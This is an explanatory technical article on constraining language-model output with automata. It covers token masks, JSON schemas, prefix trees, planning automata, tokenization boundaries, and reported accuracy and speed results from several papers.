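# Constraining Language-Model Output with Automata: Methods, Evidence and Failures

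## What it means to constrain a language model with an automaton

Constrained decoding generates text from a language model while blocking, at every step, anything that would break a stated rule. The rule usually concerns form. For example, a program that reads the model's output may need a date in one fixed layout, or a record in JSON, a text format programs commonly use to exchange data as named fields inside braces. A single missing quotation mark can make the output useless to that program. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and then accepts or rejects it. It can encode such a rule and, after each step, list what may come next.

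### How a model's next token comes about

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its vocabulary, the full set of tokens, has more than 100,000 entries in commonly used models (Koo, Liu and He, 2024, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*). The model uses the prompt and the output so far to assign every token a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

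Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The program divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to these probabilities. High temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*).

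None of this rules out malformed text. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on well-formed continuations at each of 500 steps, and a single error makes the whole output malformed. Random sampling then produces a well-formed output only about 61% of the time (0.999^500).

### A finite-state automaton at work

*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) adopts the textbook definition, in which a finite-state automaton has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a transition function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

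Take a rule for year and month: four digits, a hyphen, two digits. Eight states will do, numbered 0 to 7, with 0 as the start and 7 as the only accepting state. A digit moves the automaton one state on, except in state 4, where only a hyphen does. The string "2026-11" takes it through

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7

and the automaton accepts. It rejects "2026-1", which ends in state 6, and it rejects "2026/11", because no transition leads out of state 4 on a slash. The two rejections differ in a way that matters here. One more digit would rescue "2026-1", and nothing added to the end would rescue "2026/11". In the vocabulary of *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), a state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. (To complete the transition function, one sends every missing transition to a dead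 state.) Constrained decoding consists in never letting the output reach a dead state.

### The loop

Koo and colleagues give a general recipe, which works with any language model and any automaton:

1. From the automaton's current state, compute the mask, the list of tokens allowed and blocked at this step.
2. Block the forbidden tokens, rescale the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one, and pick a token.
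3. Feed the token to the automaton, which advances to a new state.

A token is allowed if it leaves the automaton in a live state. The end token is allowed only in an accepting state. Write p(x_t) for the model's probability of token x_t at step t, and Z_t for the sum of p over all allowed tokens. The program then samples from

q(x_t) = p(x_t) / Z_t if x_t is allowed, and q(x_t) = 0 otherwise.

The allowed mass Z_t is the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens. Suppose the output so far is "2026", which puts the automaton in state 4, and the model gives 0.50 to "-", 0.10 to "-1", 0.25 to "/" and 0.15 to a space. The automaton has no transition from state 4 for a slash or a space, so the allowed mass is 0.60, and rescaling gives 0.83 to "-" and 0.17 to "-1". If the program draws "-1", the automaton makes two transitions, one per character, and reaches state 6. Tokens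 often span several characters, so translating a rule about characters into a rule about tokens takes extra work.

The mask depends on the automaton's state, so it has to be recomputed at each step. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a rule for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". After ".2" is generated, it also blocks "." and ".2", because a second decimal point would break the rule, and only "42" and "1" remain.

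Under greedy decoding, the rescaling doesn't change which token is chosen, because dividing all the allowed probabilities by the same number keeps their order. Under random sampling, it has little effect when Z_t is close to 1, since the model would very likely have produced an allowed token anyway. But when Z_t is close to 0, the mask promotes tokens that the model rated as very unlikely, and over many steps this can distort the model's probabilities over whole outputs.

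### Nesting, and the need for a stack

A finite-state automaton's only memory is its current state, so it would need a new state for each level of nesting and cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. A pushdown automaton also has a stack. It adds a mark to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses sums with parentheses as its example. The closing-parenthesis token is blocked after "1", because the stack is empty, but allowed after "(1".

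Whether JSON output requires an automaton with a stack depends on the schema, which specifies the fields a record must have and their types. JSON in general needs a stack because it allows unlimited nesting. Koo and colleagues point out that the JSON matching a particular schema usually does not, because the schema limits how deep the nesting can go. The exception, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), is a schema that refers to itself, such as one for a page element that can contain further page elements. Finite-state machines cannot express such a schema, so OpenAI chose the more powerful formalism. In practice the gap is narrower, because every generation has a length limit. Koo and colleagues note that an output of at most 100 characters cannot nest more than 50 pairs of brackets deep, which a finite (if large) automaton can handle.

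### Sound, complete, valid, correct

A constraint is sound if it accepts only wanted outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. The year-month rule is complete but not sound, since it accepts every real month but also accepts "2026-99". Restricting the last two digits to the range 01 to 12 makes it sound. Requiring the year to begin with "20" would then make it incomplete, because it would reject "1999-12". Biagiola and colleagues argue that for programming languages with complex type systems, a constraint must either accept some bad programs or reject some good ones, and that an incomplete constraint can seriously harm output quality.

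Bhat and colleagues also apply the terms "sound" and "complete" to the program that computes the mask. The program is sound if every token it allows can still lead to an accepted string, and complete if it allows every such token. They cite earlier work that found some fast implementations producing strings outside the grammar and others blocking tokens they should have allowed. They also found a bug in the published design they set out to verify. It could allow the end token in the middle of an unfinished item, as if our automaton stopped at "2026-1". They fixed the bug and proved the corrected version sound and complete in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof rests on stated assumptions, including one about whitespace that languages such as Python may not meet.

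Even a perfect mask guarantees only that the output is valid, meaning that the automaton accepts it. Valid output can still be incorrect. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, for the year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model produced rambling text about 1895 and a place called Mille Medad. When constrained to "19" followed by two digits, it produced 1952, which has the required form but is 24 years too late.

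### What its proponents claim

The case for constrained decoding, put as strongly as its proponents put it, comes to four claims.

- Every output parses. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's current documentation, promises responses that are "always valid", with no retries needed for schema violations. In tests by Koo and colleagues on a set of hard science questions, Google's small Gemma-2B model followed the required schema in 9% of responses without a constraint and Gemma-7B in 65%. With the constraint both reached 100%.
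- The form is the same on every run. Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models speaks of "predictable, type-safe results". A customer whom Anthropic quotes in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that agent workflows "run reliably, every time".
- No training is needed. Willard and Louf call their method model agnostic, and Bhat and colleagues describe it as working on an unmodified model, since it acts only at the moment of sampling.
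- The guarantee holds whatever the input. Current documentation from OpenAI, also titled *Structured outputs*, says that the model will "always" adhere to the supplied schema. The reasoning behind this is sound as far as it goes: the program computes the mask from the rule and the output so far, and the prompt does not enter into it. A garbled or hostile question gets the same mask as a clear one.

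At launch, OpenAI reported that a GPT-4o model trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's own test of complicated schemas, and that adding the mask raised this to 100%. An older GPT-4 model scored under 40%. The mask therefore added the last seven percentage points, and training accounted for much of the other improvement, though the two models differ in more than their training on schemas. OpenAI says the output may still not match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit before completing the record.

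In such claims, "consistent" and "robust" can mean several things. Consistency can mean the same form across runs, the same answer across runs, or either of these across different wordings of the prompt or different tasks. The mask ensures only consistency of form. A model asked for a date twice at high temperature under the year-month rule may return "1987-03" and then "2026-11", which have the same form but are very different answers.

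"Robustness" also has several meanings. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, list it among the advantages of their method, meaning that outputs reliably end up in the required format without elaborate prompting. Later in the paper they use the word for how well results hold up when they change the token that switches the constraint on. Elsewhere in machine learning it commonly means that accuracy survives a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built on and those it meets in use. A mask that ignores the prompt makes the output's format robust, but by itself it gives no reason to expect the answers to stay accurate when the questions change, so their accuracy under such changes has to be tested.

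Reliably well-formed output is still useful. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, reports in *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* that with some prompt wordings, as many as half the JSON objects it got back were invalid, and a growing library of repair routines did not fix the problem. After it began supplying a schema, the output was "nearly flawless". This is one user's report, not a controlled comparison, but it describes the kind of problem that leads people to use constrained decoding.

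### The alternatives

The alternative is to ask for the format in the prompt. This takes almost no effort and often works, but as Bhat and colleagues say, it can only make errors rarer, not rule them out.

A developer can also check each output and retry when it fails. If attempts are independent and succeed with probability s, the average number needed is 1/s. That is about 1.5 attempts at Gemma-7B's 65% success rate, which many applications could tolerate, and about 11 at Gemma-2B's 9%. Unlike masking, retrying preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs.

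Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the format, makes the model more likely to produce the format but does not guarantee it. Koo and colleagues add that fine-tuning takes too many resources to be practical for formats that are uncommon or specific to one task. Alternatively, the model can answer in ordinary prose and a second model can convert the answer. Nguyen and colleagues object that this adds computation and still does not guarantee the format. These methods can be combined with a mask. OpenAI, for example, uses both training and masking.

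### From 2019 to the present

Researchers were using automata to constrain neural networks by the late 2010s, before chatbots made the idea popular. Early uses included networks that turn written text into speakable words, where an unconstrained network might read "60" as "six". *A General-Purpose Algorithm for Constrained Sequential Inference* (Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth, 2019) gave the method a general form. The automaton advances with each symbol the model produces, and any symbol it rules out gets a score of minus infinity, or a probability of zero. The paper tested this on two language tasks. In parsing, where the output is a tree showing the structure of a sentence, the constraint made every output a valid tree but slightly reduced accuracy. In labelling who did what to whom in a sentence, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.5 points, and by more when training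 data were scarce.

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) constrains models that write SQL, the language for querying databases. A parser checks each partial query as the model writes it, and the system rejects tokens that fail the check. On databases absent from the training data, 12% of the largest model's queries caused an error when run if they had been written without the checks, while 2% were unusable with them. In that 2%, the search ended without finding a valid query because PICARD examines only the few most probable tokens at each step.

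Willard and Louf's 2023 paper came with Outlines, an open-source library that computes in advance which tokens each state allows, so the program can look up the mask instead of scanning the whole vocabulary at every step. OpenAI added the technique to its commercial API in August 2024 and credited Outlines as one of its inspirations. Anthropic followed with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

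By 2026, constrained output is a standard feature. Anthropic's documentation lists 17 supported models, up to Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's guide recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects. Google recommends the feature for extracting names and dates from text, sorting text into fixed categories, and running agentic workflows, in which one program's output goes to a tool or another program without a person checking it for errors such as a missing brace.

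## Writing the rule: formats, lists of facts, and plans

Before a program can enforce a rule, someone has to write it as an automaton. Most of the work is deciding what the state must record about the output so far. For a date, the state only needs to record the position within the date. For a name from a list, it must record the letters written so far. For a household robot's plan, it must record the condition of every relevant object in the room, which can require hundreds of millions of states.

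### Schemas and API calls

A JSON schema with a fixed set of fields translates almost mechanically into an automaton. The braces, field names and punctuation become a chain of states with only one path through it, so the model has no choice there. Each value becomes a small automaton inserted in the chain. A whole number is a loop on digits, free text is a loop on any character up to the closing quotation mark, and a yes-or-no field is a fork. An optional field is a fork with one branch that skips it, and a list of values loops back to its own start.

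For an API call, a request from one program to another, the automaton also branches on the function name. After "get_weather" it requires a place, and after "send_email" it requires an address, a subject line and a text. The mask then guarantees that the function exists and that its arguments have the right names and types. The model still chooses the function and the content of every free-text field, so the mask allows a well-formed email to the wrong person.

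### Closed lists

Many fields allow only a fixed set of values, such as country names, product categories or the tools available to an agent. The usual encoding is a prefix tree, or trie, in which entries that begin with the same letters share a path until they diverge. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses the example of "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". These entries total 44 characters, but the trie needs only 29 states, including the start, because it stores "medical_" once. If one entry is the beginning of another, as "get" is of "get_user", the state after "get" is accepting and also has a transition for "_".

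Words can also share a path for their endings, such as the "ing" in "billing" and "coding". Merging every shared ending in this example leaves 24 states. Xu and Bouyarmane mistakenly state that the tree is already the smallest automaton for any finite list. The error is harmless here because both automata accept the same strings and so produce the same masks.

Their study is about lists too long for existing services. They report that OpenAI caps a list at 1,000 values and Google's Gemini fails at around 120, whereas a company may have thousands of internal tools. Their program builds the tree directly and computes in advance a mask of the tokens each state allows. With 10,000 tool names, setup took 40 milliseconds, compared with 239 for XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose engine. Finding the allowed tokens took 0.65 microseconds per step, compared with 5.9 for XGrammar. On a server handling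 256 requests at once with a list of 1,000 names, throughput was 219 requests per second, compared with 7.5. Much of that 29-fold gap comes from the simpler route that precomputed masks allow through vLLM, a piece of serving software. For a single request the tree saves little time, because applying the mask to the model's scores takes about 31 microseconds with either method.

The mask guarantees that the answer is on the list, but not that it is correct. In the most extreme test, a model had to choose among all 74,719 codes in the official US list of medical diagnoses. The tree allowed only real codes, but 0% of the model's answers were correct.

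On shorter lists, the tree helped weak models most. When Qwen3-1.7B sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories without a constraint, only 6.6% of its labels were valid and 4.8% were correct. With the tree, 24.8% were correct. But on a dataset with 150 categories, the tree lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B from 72.4% to 63.0% with the same prompt. Xu and Bouyarmane count constrained decoding as the most accurate method in 21 of 24 pairings of model and dataset. This drop doesn't show in their count because they use the better of two constrained runs, and Qwen3-8B reached 73.8% with the tree when it wrote out its reasoning first.

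### Passages copied from a source

A field can also require a passage copied word for word from a source document. A document of 1,000 characters contains about half a million possible passages, but a standard construction, the suffix automaton, never needs more than 2n states for a source of n characters. It tracks every place in the source where the text written so far occurs, and partial passages that end at exactly the same places share a state. In the source "the cat sat", "at" occurs once before a space and once at the end, so after "at" the passage can only continue with a space or stop.

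Passages copied from the source should begin and end at word boundaries, or the model can take "here" from "there". JSON requires a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string, so the automaton has to follow the source text with those backslashes added.

The mask guarantees that the quotation appears in the source. The model still chooses the passage and where to cut it, and a cut can reverse the meaning. For example, the model may copy "the bridge was unsafe" from "The minister denied that the bridge was unsafe".

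### A worked record

Suppose a newspaper archive wants a record for each article, containing the month, one of five labels (fire, flood, frost, storm, strike) and a quotation from the article:

`{"date":"2026-11","label":"flood","quote":"the river rose overnight"}`

Every part of this is finite-state. For an article of 1,000 characters, and leaving word boundaries aside, the live states are:

| Part | Live states | What makes the number grow |
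|---|---|---|
| Month, by the year-month rule | 8 | Nothing |
| Label, with shared beginnings and endings merged | 17 | Total length of the labels |
| Quotation | Under 2,000 | Length of the article |
| Braces, field names, punctuation | 31 | Number and length of the field names |

Placing one field after another only adds states. A second quotation would bring at most another 2,000 or so.

An automaton can need many more states when one part of the record restricts a later part. If a closing field had to repeat the label, the state would have to record the label throughout the quotation. That would take five copies of the quotation part, or nearly 10,000 states. If the closing field had to repeat the month, and months ran from 2000-01 to 2099-12, it would take 1,200 copies and up to 2.4 million states. Letting the fields come in any order also adds states, because the state must then record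 which fields have already appeared. With 20 fields there are over a million possible combinations, so it is better to fix the order.

### Knowledge bases

A knowledge base stores facts as entities joined by relations, such as that Cary Grant's country of citizenship was the United States. Nam and Lee (2024), in *Semantic Parsing with Candidate Expressions for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, train a small language model to translate questions into queries on such a base. A query for when Grant became a US citizen must name Grant, the United States, the relation "country of citizenship" and the qualifier "start time". Nam and Lee build a separate prefix tree for each kind of element. For one benchmark, the trees hold 14,471 entities, 363 relations and 15 time qualifiers, among other elements. A grammar of types determines which tree applies at each point, so the model can't write an entity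 where a relation belongs. The constraint raised accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Every name in the resulting query exists in the knowledge base and appears in a suitable position, but the mask doesn't check whether the names belong together. For example, the relation "country for sport" is in the same tree as "country of citizenship", so the mask would allow a query for the actor Cary Grant's country for sport. The trees allow about 76 billion combinations of two entities and a relation, nearly all of them false.

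A developer who wants the model to state only recorded facts can instead store each whole fact as an entity-relation-entity sequence in a single tree. The mask then blocks every combination missing from the knowledge base, including true facts that nobody has recorded. Someone also has to rebuild the tree whenever the knowledge base changes.

### Plans

In a plan, earlier actions determine which actions are possible now. A robot arm can't put a mug into a closed dishwasher, or pick up a cup while it is holding the mug. Each state of the automaton therefore has to describe the world. With one arm, one dishwasher and three dishes, there are 40 states if each dish is on the table, in the gripper or in the dishwasher, the gripper holds at most one dish, and the door is open or shut. With 20 dishes there are about 23 million. Each action moves the automaton from one state to another. An action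 whose preconditions fail has no transition, and the accepting states are those in which the goal holds.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) limits this growth by using two automata. One reads tokens and checks the syntax. It is compiled from the list of objects in the scene and allows an action only if the scene contains an object of a suitable type. The other reads whole actions and tracks where the agent is, what it holds, and which things are open, switched on or plugged in. A single automaton for both jobs would need a copy of the syntax for every state of the world, which for a typical task means 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. The two automata together have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes.

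The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model had to write either the actions or a series of subgoals. Some versions add lookahead, which also weighs each token by an estimate of how likely the plan is to end in an accepting state. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the plan achieved its goal.

| Method | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
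|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no constraint | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Model, mask for syntax only | 1.4 | 0.0 | 12 | 19 |
| Model, mask from both automata | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Model, both automata, trained lookahead | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |
| Search through the automata, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Classical planner | 47.2 | – | 13 | – |

The syntax-only mask made plans much worse in VirtualHome. Nearly all of them ran without error (97.3% for actions), but the model tended to produce the shortest well-formed output. When the task was to turn on a light, its entire plan was that the character was next to the light, which was already true.

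Masking with both automata works far better, but the language model accounts for only part of the result. A breadth-first search through the same automata, with no language model, did slightly better than the masked model on VirtualHome actions and beat every version that used the model on BEHAVIOR subgoals. The model did help on VirtualHome subgoals, where it added 16 points or more. The rule already contains much of the answer, since the automaton accepts a plan only when the goals listed in the prompt hold.

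The classical planner, Fast Downward, searches for a sequence of actions in a formal description of the domain. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave it the benchmark's own description, which contains more information than their automata. It solved nearly every problem as described, but fewer than half of its VirtualHome plans achieved the goal in the simulator, because the description and the simulator differ in places. This is weak evidence against classical planning, because breadth-first search, itself a simple form of planning, reached 83.8% with the automata as its rules. Most of the gap seems to come from how well each set of rules matched the simulator.

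The quality of the rules also explains the low scores on BEHAVIOR. VirtualHome prompts state each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug, and provide 82% of the preconditions, compared with 24% for BEHAVIOR prompts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled in the missing BEHAVIOR preconditions using a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules of their own, but the resulting rules rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans.

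They also ran newer models without constraints. On VirtualHome actions, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 87.9%, a little below the constrained Llama model's 90.4%. On BEHAVIOR actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 84%, compared with 34% for the constrained Llama model. A good rule can make up for a weak model when the rule covers the task, but it helps much less when success depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

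### Beyond finite states

The best-known limit of finite-state rules is that they can't express unlimited nesting. A pushdown automaton can, using a stack, but the stack can take infinitely many forms. A program therefore can't compute a mask for each form in advance and has to check some tokens against the stack during generation.

Agreement between distant fields is harder to enforce. A finite-state automaton needs a separate copy of the states between the fields for each possible value, as with the repeated month, and no finite number of copies is enough for free text of any length. Adding a stack sometimes helps. An automaton with a stack can check that a list of names and a list of prices have the same length by adding a mark for each name and removing one for each price. But this removes all the marks, so it can't also check that a third list, of quantities, has the same length.

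*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) uses a grammar that attaches logical conditions to ordinary rules, so it can require, for example, that three counts be equal. The program keeps every partial parse of the output so far, and a logic solver allows a token only if it extends at least one parse without breaking a condition. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially.

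Valid output can still be useless, so the system adds Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries many valid continuations, scores the finished outputs with a task-specific measure, and explores the promising branches further. When Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had to generate strings with equal numbers of a, b and c, its accuracy rose from 3.3% to 100%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the grammar enforces the equal counts and the score measures the distance to the requested length.

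Blocksworld, a set of 600 puzzles about restacking blocks, is a better test. The same small model's success rate rose from 0% to 74%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 23.2% to 96.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98.5% without constraints but used about 1,540 tokens per puzzle, compared with 590.

On 50 of the puzzles, the small model with the rule alone made only legal moves but solved just 6%. Sampling many legal plans and keeping the best-scoring one raised this to 56%, and the full tree search raised it to 76%. With search but a rule that covered only syntax, the model solved 38%. The scoring uses a classical planning program's estimate of the distance to the goal, so here too some of the planning ability comes from outside the language model.

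Many distant parts of a computer program must agree, since a variable must exist before the program uses it and must have a suitable type. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks the program's structure instead of its characters. The tool builds a compact description of all the programs that an unfinished program could still become, removes those that break the rule, and allows the next token only if some remain. In the paper's example, the output is a sum of odd numbers whose total must be even. After "1+2" the tool blocks a plus sign, because that would end the second number at 2, which is even. It allows another 2, since "1+221" is still possible.

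They tested this on two kinds of task, with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, each at five temperatures. One task was to rewrite a short formula in a toy language as an equivalent one. CodeLlama-7B succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts with a mask for syntax only, and in 41 with the equivalence check. The grammar accepted a row of words as a series of function calls, so with the syntax mask alone the model could write "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" and still produce syntactically valid output. The equivalence check blocks this because the words refer to variables that don't exist.

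The other task was to write programs in TypeScript, a common web language. A program counted as a success if it compiled, whether or not it did what the prompt asked. CodeLlama-13B succeeded in 259 of 360 attempts without a constraint, 236 with the syntax mask and 319 with type checking. The syntax mask reduced the number of successes because Nagy and colleagues wrote a grammar for only part of TypeScript. With an earlier checker, which was built specifically for TypeScript and covered more of the language, the model succeeded in 347 attempts. But developers can write new rules for the general tool without handling every detail of the syntax again.

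For CodeLlama-13B writing TypeScript, the added time was 107 to 173 milliseconds per token, on top of about 81 for the model itself, so generation took more than twice as long. Nagy and colleagues call the added time "a very small price to pay". It may be acceptable for a short function, but it would be a serious drawback in a service with many users.

Such a checker cannot establish that an output is true, because it only compares the output with what its author wrote into the rule, and the author may be wrong about the world. Yidou-Weng and colleagues note that on a real robot their guarantee holds only for the scene as the robot's camera and software have interpreted it. They ran three tabletop tasks 20 times each. All 60 plans satisfied the rule, and the robot completed the task in 51 runs. In the other nine, it misperceived an object or failed to grasp it.

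## Translating the rule into the model's tokens

The automata described so far read characters, but a language model writes tokens, and token boundaries often don't match the boundaries between syntactic units. Koo and colleagues give the example of the API call `foo(x="bar")`. A parser divides it into a function name, an opening bracket, an argument name, an equals sign, a quoted value and a closing bracket. A model might write it as `foo(`, `x`, `="`, `ba`, `r` and `")`. The token `="` contains both the equals sign and the start of the quoted value, while "bar" takes two tokens. The same text can also have several tokenizations. A model whose vocabulary contains "f", "oo" and "foo" can write "foo" as one token or two.

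To compute a mask, a program has to work out whether the automaton can read all of a token's characters and which state it then reaches. It has to do this from each state of the automaton, for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

### Composing two machines

Koo and colleagues do this with standard operations on automata. One of their examples is the pattern (foo)+d, which means "foo" one or more times and then "d", so it accepts "food" and "foofood". The character automaton has five states, with 0 as the start and 4 as the only accepting state:

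0 –f→ 1 –o→ 2 –o→ 3 –d→ 4, plus a transition on "f" from 3 back to 1.

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of the tokens f, oo, foo, food and d.

1. Build a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. This one reads tokens and writes the characters they spell. It has a root state, where it starts and ends, and one loop for each token. The loop for "foo" writes "f" and then "o" without reading anything. It then reads the token "foo" while writing the last "o", and returns to the root. Loops with the same first letters can share their first steps, as in a prefix tree, so five states are enough here. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, and one copy serves every rule for that model.

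2. Compose the transducer with the character automaton, which means feeding the output of the first into the second. A token survives at a given state if the character automaton can read everything the token's loop writes. From state 0, the loop for "food" takes the automaton through 1, 2 and 3 to 4, so the composed machine has a path from 0 to 4 that reads the single token "food". The loop for "oo" fails at once, because state 0 has no transition on "o".

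3. Determinize the result. After writing "fo", the composed machine could be in the middle of "foo" or of "food", and only the token at the end of the loop settles which. Determinization is a textbook algorithm that merges such alternatives until each state has at most one transition per token. The program then has to remember only one current state.

4. Read the mask off each state. The allowed tokens are the labels on the transitions that leave it.

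| State | Output so far (example) | Allowed tokens, and the state each leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | f → 1, foo → 3, food → 4 |
| 1 | f | oo → 3 |
| 3 | foo | f → 1, foo → 3, food → 4, d → 4 |
| 4 | food | only the end token |

State 2 has dropped out because no token in this vocabulary ends after "fo".

Koo and colleagues prove that the resulting automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the text it spells matches the pattern. It therefore accepts every tokenization of a matching text. The text "food" has three (food; foo, d; f, oo, d), and each additional "foo" doubles the number, so ten copies of "foo" followed by "d" have 1,536.

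The proof covers only texts that can be built from the vocabulary's tokens. If a rule requires hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F as well as digits, and the vocabulary contains only digits, the model can't produce the numbers with letters. Gaps in the vocabulary can also leave the model with no valid next token. Without the token "oo", state 1 would still be live for characters, since "f" can be extended to "food", but no token would lead out of it. The program therefore has to check for dead states after the translation as well as before. Vocabularies with a token for every possible byte avoid both problems.

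### The vocabulary index

Willard and Louf had computed the same masks a year earlier with a more direct method. For each token, their program finds the states that have a transition on the token's first character. From each of these states, it walks the automaton through the remaining characters and, if the walk succeeds, adds the token to that state's list. For "oo", the candidates are states 1 and 2. The walk from state 1 ends in state 3, but the walk from state 2 reaches state 3 after one "o" and then fails, so the program lists "oo" only under state 1.

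The result is the index behind Willard and Louf's library, Outlines. With a hash table, the average lookup time is about the same for any vocabulary size. When they wrote their paper, the Guidance library had no such index. At every step it matched the output again from the beginning and went through all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so generating long outputs became very slow.

In 2024, Koo and colleagues timed their method against Outlines, which took tens of seconds to compile a JSON schema and a few seconds for simpler patterns. Their program took a few milliseconds or less, roughly 7,000 times faster, mainly because it used a highly optimized automata library. It also took only a few microseconds per token, compared with tens of microseconds for Outlines, but they acknowledge that both are negligible next to the model's computing time. The faster compilation matters most when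 the rule changes with every request. The speedup is hard to check because the method had no open-source implementation, which is why Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) left it out of their speed tests in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*.

Composition also works for pushdown automata without changing how tokens are treated. By contrast, Outlines did not then let a token span more than one grammar element, and this kind of restriction can change the model's answers.

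### Forced token boundaries

Koo and colleagues show the effect with two possible calls, foo(123) and bar(456). Each has one tokenization that respects the boundary between name and bracket and one that crosses it, for example with the token `r(4`. The model's scores are:

| Call | Tokens cross the boundary | Tokens stop at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| bar(456) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

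If every tokenization is allowed, foo(123) is the best output. If tokens have to stop at the boundary, only the right-hand column remains and bar(456) is best. The output is still valid, so a format check would not detect that the constraint changed the answer.

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, measured what this costs. They call tokens that cross a boundary bridge tokens, and their system, DOMINO, has a setting for how many boundaries a token may cross. The test used 400 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The models saw five worked examples and had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON. Mistral 7B scored as follows:

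| Boundaries a token may cross | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No constraint at all | 41.5 |
| None | 30.8 |
| One | 10.0 |
| Any number | 41.8 |

The drop from 41.5% to 30.8% is 43 problems, too many to attribute to chance. The difference between 41.5% and 41.8% is a single problem, so the aligned constraint had almost no effect on accuracy here. Allowing one crossing was worse than allowing none, so a partial fix can make results worse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the model's spacing changes depending on which tokens it can use. Without tokens such as `},`, Llama-2 13B could not write a list of more than one object, and with no crossings allowed it solved no problems. Both models date from 2023, and stronger ones may handle awkward boundaries better.

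Symptoms of forced boundaries include odd spaces and line breaks, high perplexity (meaning the model finds the text unlikely), and lower accuracy than the same prompt gives without a mask. The fix is to allow every token whose characters fit the rule, as the composed automaton does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a constraint minimally invasive if the constrained model can still produce every valid output that the unconstrained model can produce from the same prompt. This suggests a quick check using greedy decoding, where any output that is valid without the mask should be unchanged with it. Passing the check doesn't rule out distortion under random sampling, which remains even when the translation is perfect.

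Templates cause a related problem. To save time, some programs insert fixed text, such as field names, without running the model. A separate tokenizer then divides this text into tokens, which may differ from those the model would have chosen. Mistral 7B solved 34.5% of the GSM8K problems with a Guidance template and 40.3% with a Guidance grammar that left the spacing free, but generation with the grammar ran at about half the speed of unconstrained decoding. In one example, the output from templates had a perplexity of about 25, compared with about 4 for the model's own JSON.

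A common remedy is token healing. The program removes the last token before the model takes over, then lets the model choose any token that begins with the removed characters. This repairs the join but leaves the other inserted tokens unchanged. Guidance was already using token healing in the example.

### Unusual tokenizations

Allowing every tokenization also has a drawback. A tokenizer normally divides a given text in only one way, called the canonical tokenization, and models learn from text divided this way. If the toy tokenizer always takes the longest match, it turns "food" into one token, so a model trained on its output would never see the word split into "f", "oo", "d". Models still sometimes write non-canonical sequences, and *Canonical Autoregressive Generation* (2025) argues that these are unlikely to improve results and do harm. A mask can also lock the model into a non-canonical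 sequence. For example, if the model samples "f", the mask allows only "oo" next.

One can detect the problem by tokenizing the finished text again and comparing the result with the tokens the model wrote. Adding an automaton that accepts only canonical token sequences prevents it, and Koo and colleagues say their method can incorporate one without other changes. In the toy example, this would allow only "foo" and "food" at the start and after each "foo". The model would then have to choose between "foo" and "food" earlier, because once it has written "foo", it can no longer add "d" to make "food", whose canonical form is a single token.

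The extra automaton is very large for a real vocabulary, because almost any token can follow almost any other. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) puts it at 50,000 states and nearly 2.5 billion transitions for GPT-2. Storing only the few forbidden pairs takes much less space, and the paper's own method never builds the automaton.

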